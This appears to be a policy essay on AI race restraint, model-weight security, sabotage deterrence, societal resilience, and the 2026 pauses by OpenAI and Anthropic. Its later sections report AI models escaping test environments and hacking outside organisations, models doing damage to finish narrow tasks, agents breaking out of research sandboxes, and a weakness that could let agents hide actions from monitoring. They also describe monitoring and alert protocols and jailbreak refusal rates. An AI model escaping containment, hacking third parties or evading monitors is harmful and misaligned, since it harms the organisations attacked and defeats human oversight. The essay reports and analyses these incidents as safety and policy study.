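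Rivals can also use a model's answers to train a cheaper model, a technique called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of doing this with millions of requests to American models. A developer could therefore lose part of its lead through its own product, even if its weights were perfectly secure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic expects that preventing distillation may make stealing the weights more tempting.

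### How well developers could resist a state

RAND grades the security of AI systems from level 1 to level 5. A level 3 system can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, addresses an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

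Leading developers appear to be well short of that. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most were between levels 2 and 3, with some much lower. About a year later, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3. These are informal judgements, but Anthropic's own account supports them. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it aimed to protect weights against most non-state attackers, and that stopping states with novel methods of attack would take more investment than it had yet made. According to the blogger's commentary, it added in the August report that no frontier developer could stop such states.

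Some developers may not meet even level 3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that developers could put in place within six to twelve months.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen weights would have strong reason to hide it.

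Thiergart and her colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They concentrate on the slowest steps, such as building secure facilities and persuading chipmakers to add protections that take years to design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies can't reach level 5 without governments, and that companies have too little reason to try because much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Securing model weights therefore has some of the same free-rider problem as restraint.

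Strong security also slows research. The draft standard restricts how much data can leave the most protected areas, which may rule out training a model across distant sites. A company in a close race has reason to postpone such measures, but a slowdown would give it time to install them. Restraint and weight security therefore support each other. But a pause that began now would start before these measures were in place, when a determined state could probably steal the weights.

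The same controls make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of a data centre, a danger that has seemed more likely since AI agents left their test environments in 2026.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states rely on a different source of restraint, the threat of sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival try to dominate the world with superintelligence, because the rival could crush the others if it succeeded, and everyone might die if it lost control of its AI. The others would therefore sabotage the project first. Because every state can foresee this, none should try to dominate the others in this way.

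They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The responses range from spying and covert disruption to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because neither side could verify it and each would fear the other's secret work.

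Hardening data centres can weaken deterrence by making sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth −50. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the bid, its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so the state holds back. If hardening reduces that chance to 60%, the expected value rises to 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, and the state goes ahead. The bid breaks even when rivals have a two-thirds chance of stopping it.

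Hardening could also provoke an attack. If a rival has an 80% chance of stopping the project today but expects only a 60% chance once the defences are finished, it has a reason to attack before then.

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider such fortification impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Rivals could also disrupt construction or threaten something else the state values. The three still want states to formally agree not to attempt fortification, because even rumours of it could cause alarm.

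### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A state that relies on sabotage has to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it. If it misjudges, it either attacks a harmless project or lets a dangerous one finish. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. Inspections would help, but deterrence would then depend partly on verification, and the lack of verification was one of their main reasons for rejecting a moratorium.

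Sabotage could also start a war. The proposal tries to limit this risk by having states make clear in advance how they would escalate, develop cyber options so that they needn't use physical force, and build large data centres far from cities. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), instead considers how to prevent attacks on AI projects. He includes hardening among his remedies because an attack that will probably fail is less tempting. Hardening may therefore make war over an AI project less likely but the project itself more likely to succeed, so whether it is an improvement depends on whether the war or the project is more dangerous.

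The nuclear comparison is also inexact. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to be destroyed, but a state whose AI project fails can try again. If failure means a loss of 20 instead of 50 in the example above, even an 80% chance of sabotage no longer deters, because the bid is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they think it would give states a reason to become more transparent in the meantime. Failure might also be worse than it looks. Thiergart argues in her talk that once AI systems do most AI research, a developer sabotaged at the critical moment may never catch up. She concludes that American developers must protect themselves against sabotage. This is reasonable for each developer, but it removes the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

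James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, questions how much a state would fear falling behind. He expects nuclear powers to remain able to destroy one another whatever AI can do, so even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade them. If he is right, the lagging state has less reason to risk a war through sabotage, and its threat to sabotage is less credible. But Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

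### What missile defence did to arms control

Missile defence is the closest historical test of whether protection undermines restraint that rests on vulnerability. Suppose two nuclear powers have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. A shield that can stop 100 missiles is almost useless against a full attack, but it could stop all 100 that the victim had left to fire back. The shield therefore helps a side that strikes first, and its rival would naturally respond by building more missiles.

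The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made a similar case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. By 1972, the Soviet Union had accepted the argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed that year, allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. On the same day as the treaty, the two governments signed an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. They had concluded that they could not limit offensive weapons for long if either was free to build missile defences.

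The treaty did not end the arms race. The interim agreement limited launchers, not warheads, and both countries then added thousands of warheads to their missiles. Limits on defence removed one reason to build more weapons but left others in place.

In 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. When he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, they nearly agreed to halve their strategic weapons within five years, and they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, offering instead to share the technology, and the meeting ended without an agreement. The prospect of a shield was enough to block a deal, even though the shield did not exist and many scientists doubted that it ever would. Hendrycks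 and his co-authors fear that rumours of fortified data centres might have a similar effect.

The deadlock began to ease in 1987, when Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed that treaty in December. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991, although the United States had not given up SDI. By then the shield looked less feasible and relations had improved, so we can't conclude from this episode that a working defence would have been harmless to arms control.

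The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The next day, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and blamed the American withdrawal.

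Arms control nevertheless continued for some time. Just before the withdrawal took effect, the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550 in 2010. The American defence against long-range missiles grew to only 44 interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia could therefore reduce its arsenal and still be sure of retaliating.

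This record partly supports the idea that defence undermines restraint. Missile defence delayed one agreement, helped to end another, and encouraged Russia to develop new weapons. But it did not prevent cuts as long as each side could still punish the other. A modest improvement in a data centre's security might similarly cause friction without ending deterrence. However, AI projects lack the large margin that thousands of warheads provided, and outsiders can't count vulnerabilities in a data centre as they count missiles.

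### Defences that make restraint safer

Other defences can help states hold back. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how states that want only to be safe can still threaten one another. When one arms itself for protection, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in response. Jervis argued that this problem eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state that can hold off a surprise attack loses less if a neighbour it trusted cheats, so it can cooperate at less risk.

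In the two-actor AI game, when each actor stood to lose 45 in a catastrophe, holding back against a racing rival was worth 1.5 and racing was worth 2, so an actor would hold back only if it trusted its rival to do the same. Suppose a secure network makes it harder for a rival with better AI to coerce an actor that held back, and this is worth 1 to that actor. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 2.5, and each actor does best to hold back whatever the other does.

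Charles Glaser extended the argument in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). If defence has the advantage, a state gains less by cheating on an arms agreement, so the others can accept weaker verification. A state can also show it has no hostile plans by choosing forces that are good for defence but poor for attack. By this reasoning, a government that hardens its hospitals and banks gives its rivals little cause for alarm. Burying its largest AI data centre would not reassure them as much, because outsiders can't tell whether the government is guarding a paused project or preparing a bid for dominance.

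Neither Jervis nor Glaser thought every shield was defensive in this sense. Jervis noted that some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Protecting a missile field preserves a country's ability to retaliate, while protecting its cities could let it attack without fear of retaliation. Glaser argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that even near-perfect shields on both sides might be unstable, because a small improvement in one side's weapons could suddenly expose the other.

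### Temptation to steal or power to punish

For AI, the corresponding test is whether hardening removes a rival's temptation to steal or its power to punish. Securing model weights mainly removes the temptation, while a bunker around a data centre mainly removes the power to punish. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* puts theft, sabotage and manipulation under a single security goal, and cutting a network off from the internet keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. The same problem arises for Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want developers to keep weights away from terrorists but also list the theft of weights among the covert measures a state might take against a threatening project.

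Facilities can, to some extent, be protected against theft without being equally protected against sabotage. In the draft standard by Thiergart and her colleagues, the construction rules for a facility depend on whether its owner wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. A cap on the data that can leave a building hinders a thief much more than a saboteur. States could adopt such measures first and agree not to build bunkers. They could also accept joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and his co-authors mention as a way to stabilise deterrence. Each side could then stop a forbidden project however well protected the site was.

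How much hardening weakens restraint depends on what enforces that restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps to the agreed pace because its rival would otherwise go back to racing, and hardening its own data centre wouldn't protect it from that. Hardening threatens restraint much more between states that hold back only because each expects the other to sabotage its project if it doesn't.

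## Shared defences and protection against those outside an agreement

An agreement between two states or a few companies doesn't bind anyone else. Criminals can still download open-weight models, and developers that refused to sign can continue their work. The parties therefore need protection against outsiders even if they keep their own promises. Some writers conclude that governments should concentrate on this protection and mostly give up on limits. Others want limits to gain time to build the protection.

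### The case for resilience in place of limits

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies can release.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. Governments could enforce nuclear non-proliferation, with great effort, because it is hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. To maintain a longer gap, governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and these controls would become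 more intrusive as capabilities advanced. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat them, and the damage would be greatest in a society that had prepared no other defences.

Resilience spreads protection across many organisations. In an invented example, a ban keeps dangerous models from attackers 90% of the time, leaving a 10% risk, while five independent defences that each stop only 40% of attacks together let through about 8%. Using both would cut the risk to below 1%. But the ban lowers the risk by 90 percentage points on its own and by only seven once the defences are in place. The example also assumes that the defences are independent, and one capable AI system might find a way past several of them.

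Cybersecurity is their main precedent. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet by themselves, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching. Nobody dealt with the problem by restricting access to computers. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained from them because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. Governments can also defend against biological attacks without limiting AI development. An attacker with good advice from an AI system still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials.

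Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments spend little on resilience, despite its usefulness, because so many people have to act. Legislators must find the money, agencies must work together, and schools, hospitals and power companies must change how they operate. They say the American government is bad at this kind of coordination. A restriction on AI companies, by contrast, needs only a decision by the president, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

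The two writers warn that governments that neglect resilience now will be forced to impose harsher and less effective restrictions later. They therefore see it as an advantage that defence can replace limits. However, their argument is mainly about who can use a given capability, and applies less directly to how fast the leading companies create new ones. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

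### Restraint as a way to buy time

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise doubts that governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely. Once somebody has built a model with that capability, the cost of building another falls quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, while two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

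Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can secure power stations, stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the open release of dangerous capabilities, and that researchers get better at forecasting them so that defenders can start earlier.

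A slowdown by the leading companies can lengthen or shorten the buffer, depending on what everyone else does. In the hypothetical timetable below, the leading companies are six months from a new hacking ability, and other developers are a year behind them.

| | Leaders reach the ability | Others reach it | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Leaders pause for six months, others advance independently | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
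| Leaders pause for six months, others can only copy them | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Everyone develops at half speed | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |

In the second row, the pause does not delay criminals, and it halves the warning defenders get from seeing the ability at the frontier first. A pause that outsiders can ignore therefore makes good forecasts more important. In the third row, defenders have six more months before the ability spreads, although the buffer does not get longer.

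Bernardi and colleagues also want developers to release models in stages so that society has time to adapt. For example, if criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents to make stolen data less useful. The researchers compare such measures to climate adaptation and say they complement limits on AI, by which they mean only that society should do both.

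Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, combines the two approaches differently. He advocates defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, without concentrating power in a central authority. Critics replied that advanced AI might arrive within a few years, before these defences are ready. In *d/acc* (2025), he accepts this as the most compelling objection and considers two remedies.

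He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week, each from a different international body. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own military.

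Buterin considers both remedies temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. The pause would give time to develop defences that last. Developers lose little by accepting it in advance, since it stays unused until a crisis, so it should be easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown. But someone must recognise the crisis and withhold a signature in time. Governments might wait too long if they trusted their defences, or refuse to install the chips if they distrusted the signatories.

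Neither Toner nor Buterin promises that there will be enough time. Toner says she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with machines more capable than people.

### Protecting those who hold back

Defence can also support restraint by making it less costly to be left behind. In the two-actor game, suppose that secure networks and a strong economy raise what an actor left behind gets, before any catastrophe, from 6 to 9. With a possible loss of L = 45, holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does, as in the previous section's example of a secure network. With L = 30, the same protection is not enough:

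| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| A races | 11, 6 | 5, 5 |

If its rival holds back, each actor would still rather race, because it gets 11 instead of 10. But if its rival races, it now does better to hold back. So neither joint restraint nor a joint race is an equilibrium. In both stable outcomes, one actor races and the other holds back. These outcomes are better than a joint race, because the probability of catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and both actors get more than 5. The danger is that both race, each hoping the other will hold back.

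Compensating an actor that falls behind relieves its fear of that outcome but doesn't remove the temptation to get ahead. To secure joint restraint at L = 30, the protection would also have to reduce what a lone racer gains. If a lone racer's payoff before losses fell from 14 to 12, perhaps because it could no longer coerce its neighbour, racing alone would be worth 9 after losses, and both actors would hold back.

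In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) gives a reason to think coming second might be tolerable. He expects AI to cause frequent accidents, so an actor's long-term benefit depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. An actor that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake the early winner. If the winner gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents, while a rival that starts two years later gains 10 and loses only 3, the rival's total net gain overtakes the winner's before the end of the fifth year.

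A state that believed this would have less reason to race. But Jackson's argument covers futures between abundance and catastrophe, and it would fail if the first state to build a powerful system could use that system to stop its rivals from catching up. The same resilience would also make starting early less harmful to a state that chose to race.

Outsiders can undermine restraint even between actors who trust each other. With L = 45 and the original payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 9.5. Suppose criminals using outside models would reduce the payoff of an actor that holds back by 1, while an actor that races could stop them with its better AI. Mutual restraint is then worth 9, less than racing alone, so both actors race. A shared defence that reduced the loss from criminals to below 0.5 would make restraint possible again. If the criminals did the same damage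 to both actors whatever their pace, the defence would not affect the choice.

Rivals may find such threats easier to discuss than their own competition. Members of the American and Chinese delegations to an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019 wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* together, though they were not negotiating for their governments.

### Defences as a reason to join

An agreement could also offer its members defences that outsiders don't get. In the earlier example with five AI companies, a member of a full pact gains $2 billion by leaving. If members also share defences worth $3 billion to each, and a company loses access when it leaves, it loses $1 billion overall by leaving.

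However, the defences may reduce the value of the slowdown they are meant to secure. If the defences halve the savings from slowing down, the slowdown costs the five companies more than it saves them, as described earlier. No company would leave on its own, because it would lose the defences. But all five would be better off keeping the shared defences and dropping the slowdown, so the agreement could include every company and still do very little to slow AI.

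Sharing information about attacks is promising. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. With illustrative values in Bono's formula, the defender's investment cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%. An attacker that doubles the strength of its attacks raises the chance to 33%, or to 44% if it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI.

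If the defender then has to spread the same investment over ten systems, and nothing it learns from one helps with another, the chance for each system rises to 63%, almost as bad as the 67% with no AI defence. If every lesson carries over fully, the chance stays at 44%.

No single organisation sees enough attacks to learn all these lessons. Bono argues that organisations therefore share too little information and spend too much on private defences that only divert attackers to others. He has not formally derived this conclusion for cases with many defenders. If he is right, a group that pools its information can offer each member a benefit it could not get alone, and that benefit increases as the group grows.

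Some defences are poor incentives to join an agreement because outsiders benefit from them anyway. A patch for widely used software is most useful if everybody installs it. If members kept it from outsiders, attackers could take over outsiders' computers and use them against members.

### How climate negotiators came to accept adaptation

Climate talks are the longest test of whether offering protection helps or harms an agreement on restraint. In the 1980s, policymakers regarded adaptation as an important option. For much of the next two decades, people who wanted emission cuts treated it with distaste, partly because they feared it would distract from them (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, *Climate change 2007*, 2007). In 1992, Al Gore, soon to be the American vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness". He later said he had been wrong to think that adaptation subtracted from prevention,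 because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help (Pielke, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

The silence on adaptation came from worries about money as well as fear of weakening mitigation. Lisa Schipper, a social scientist who attended many of the negotiations, recalls in Undark's *The fervent debate over the best way to confront global warming* (2022) that richer countries avoided the subject because they worried about having to pay. Developing countries nevertheless won a promise in the 1992 climate convention that richer countries would help the most vulnerable meet the costs of adaptation.

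Neglecting adaptation also did harm. Pielke and colleagues point to the Philippines, where policymakers worried about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping lowered the land by several centimetres or more. The money available under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, was for damage from climate change, which was only a small part of such risks. A government that delayed AI defences to keep up pressure for restraint could make a similar mistake, because hospitals with weak networks are already vulnerable to ordinary criminals.

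Neglecting adaptation didn't lead to much restraint either. Pielke and colleagues wrote that many rich nations were still failing to reduce their emissions. We can't know whether emissions would have been even higher if negotiators had embraced adaptation earlier.

*History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the UNFCCC* (Singh and Bose, 2018) dates the change to 2007, when negotiators first treated adaptation as a separate pillar. Later decisions gave it the same formal status as mitigation. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes both a temperature goal and an adaptation goal. It requires every party to submit an emissions pledge but lets each decide how much to promise.

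### Whether the money secured emission pledges

Rich countries have sometimes tried to link money to emission cuts. In Copenhagen in 2009, they promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020 for both adaptation and mitigation, and tied the promise to meaningful emission cuts and transparency. By the OECD's count, they reached that sum only in 2022. Adaptation has received the smaller share, 27% of climate finance according to an OECD estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues.

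The money may have helped bring developing countries into the Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined. The case that it secured ambitious pledges is weaker. Singh and Bose report that the first round of pledges would lead to at least 3°C of warming, although the agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

The most recent UN climate conference, COP31, fits this pattern. It ended in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 without an overall political agreement, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels. A year earlier, countries had committed to tripling adaptation finance by 2035, but *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a baseline or a way to track progress.

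At COP 31, countries adopted decisions on the Adaptation Fund, the global adaptation goal and national adaptation plans. They failed to agree on the work programme for more ambitious emission cuts or on guidance for what emission pledges should contain, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Third World Network). Chatterjee and Kung say many developing countries would have accepted the overall text despite its weaknesses on finance, and they blame the European Union for its collapse. The EU said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

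So countries can keep cooperating on protection when they can't agree on restraint. The old fear that other measures will replace restraint persists in the talks, but in Antalya it concerned carbon capture. According to Mail & Guardian, opponents of the draft warned that governments could use that technology to justify continued fossil fuel production.

All this is weak evidence about cause and effect. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so there is no comparable group that was offered no money. Rich countries also paid late, so modest pledges might reflect doubts about the payments rather than a lack of interest in the money. Many of the countries that most need help with adaptation emit very little, so even a generous bargain with them would barely change total emissions.

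Singh and Bose consider adaptation finance a legal obligation and a debt that richer countries owe for the damage they have caused. It was never designed only to pay for emission cuts, and a country that sees it this way has no reason to pledge larger cuts in return. Smaller states that had no part in building AI might see help against AI attacks the same way.

An AI agreement that offered help with defences as an inducement would have to state what members owe in return and stop helping those that broke their promises. The threat to stop helping may not be credible, because withdrawing protection from a country's hospitals would mainly hurt patients and might expose other members to attacks that began there.

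### Sharing tools that can also attack

Many AI defences, unlike sea walls, can also help attackers. A system that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can find the same flaws for a thief. Civil nuclear technology has a similar weakness. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried, because fuzzers ended up helping defenders more than attackers. That record is encouraging for tools that everyone has, but it is weaker evidence about a deal between hostile states, each of which wants to protect its own networks and break into the other's. Defenders also benefit more slowly because, as Bono points out, they have to turn a discovered flaw into a change that doesn't disrupt the system, while an attacker can adapt immediately.

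Early access to a frontier model could give defenders a head start. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders with frontier systems might find and repair flaws faster than attackers with widely available models could exploit them. Sharing early access works best if the recipients are hospitals, power companies and software makers that have no interest in attacking anyone. If the recipient is a rival AI developer or its government, early access may help it catch up, for example by training its own model on the frontier model's answers. Sharing would then reduce the lead that let the frontier developer pause without being overtaken.

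The parties could share what their defensive tools produce without sharing the tools. One state could send another a list of flaws in the software that runs both countries' power grids, along with the repairs, or warn it that a criminal group was preparing an attack. The recipient could still use a reported flaw against systems that nobody had repaired yet, so both states would need to repair their own systems first. They could also let a jointly supervised system inspect each country's software, but each state would have to trust that the system did not tell the other about flaws in its software.

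## What AI developers and governments have done

By early December 2026, no group of companies or states had agreed on a joint limit to AI development. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped parts of their work, and several governments had responded to calls for a slowdown. In most of the pauses, a company stopped because it thought its defences were too weak and resumed once it had strengthened them. In August, Anthropic turned down a pause because it felt protected, the clearest case of a company doing so, but it kept asking for a joint limit.

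### The incidents behind the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, Meta reported a similar break-in, and in September, Google reported three.

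All four companies' models did this during cybersecurity tests. Developers run such tests as a defence, to learn how dangerous a model is, but these tests caused harm themselves. In Anthropic's case, someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in an outside tester's system. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames both poor security and the willingness of Anthropic's models to do damage to complete a narrow task.

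### Pauses that waited for safeguards

The table shows the main pauses the two companies have described. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

| Company and time | What it stopped | What it wanted in place first | What happened next |
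|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks, for about a month | Repairs and a new review process | It reinstated faulty tasks once it had fixed them |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Work resumed in stages |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | The run restarted |
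| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Software that blocks escape attempts, and rules for testers | Most work had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Repairs after simulated escapes | Training resumed |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better protection of model weights, and better alignment | Due to start in January |

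OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow development of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required this because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the policy's "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

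OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards. Stronger barriers separate risky work from the internet and from other internal networks. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

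This monitoring also slows development. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could therefore do only about 83% as much of that work.

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August because the new safeguards that had justified the pause were in place. Better defences therefore mean shorter pauses, which looks like substitution, but they can also make a company more willing to pause. Suppose a company loses $100 million for each week it pauses and values the extra safety at $500 million. It will pause if the safeguards take three weeks to build, at a cost of $300 million, but not if they take ten, at a cost of $1 billion.

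Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause, having argued for using such delays to prepare defences. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her saying that pacing meant companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length.

The value of such a pause depends on the standard for ending it, and so far each company has judged for itself whether it has met that standard. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach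 the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that their review at OpenAI earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

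The September pause also produced a shared defence that anyone can install. While testing its own defences, OpenAI discovered that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released updated versions only after OpenAI told them about the risk.

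Anthropic's latest delay, a six-week pause in pretraining its next frontier Claude model, did not follow an incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. In his November essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks.

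Anthropic used its delay to gain time for defence. It announced the delay without a matching promise from anyone else, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* stop together to let safety catch up. Better protection of Anthropic's model weights would also reduce the downsides of a later pause.

### How safeguards cleared Astra for release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said it would release the model soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, and that more users who defend computer systems would get access later. Under the definitions used here, this restriction is a defence because it limits who can use a capability, not how capable the model is.

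OpenAI supported its decision with tests. When people tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by placing tempting targets around a very hard task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried to.

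These are OpenAI's own results, and Astra did not refuse every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would also have to get past other filters, and OpenAI can block accounts that make repeated attempts.

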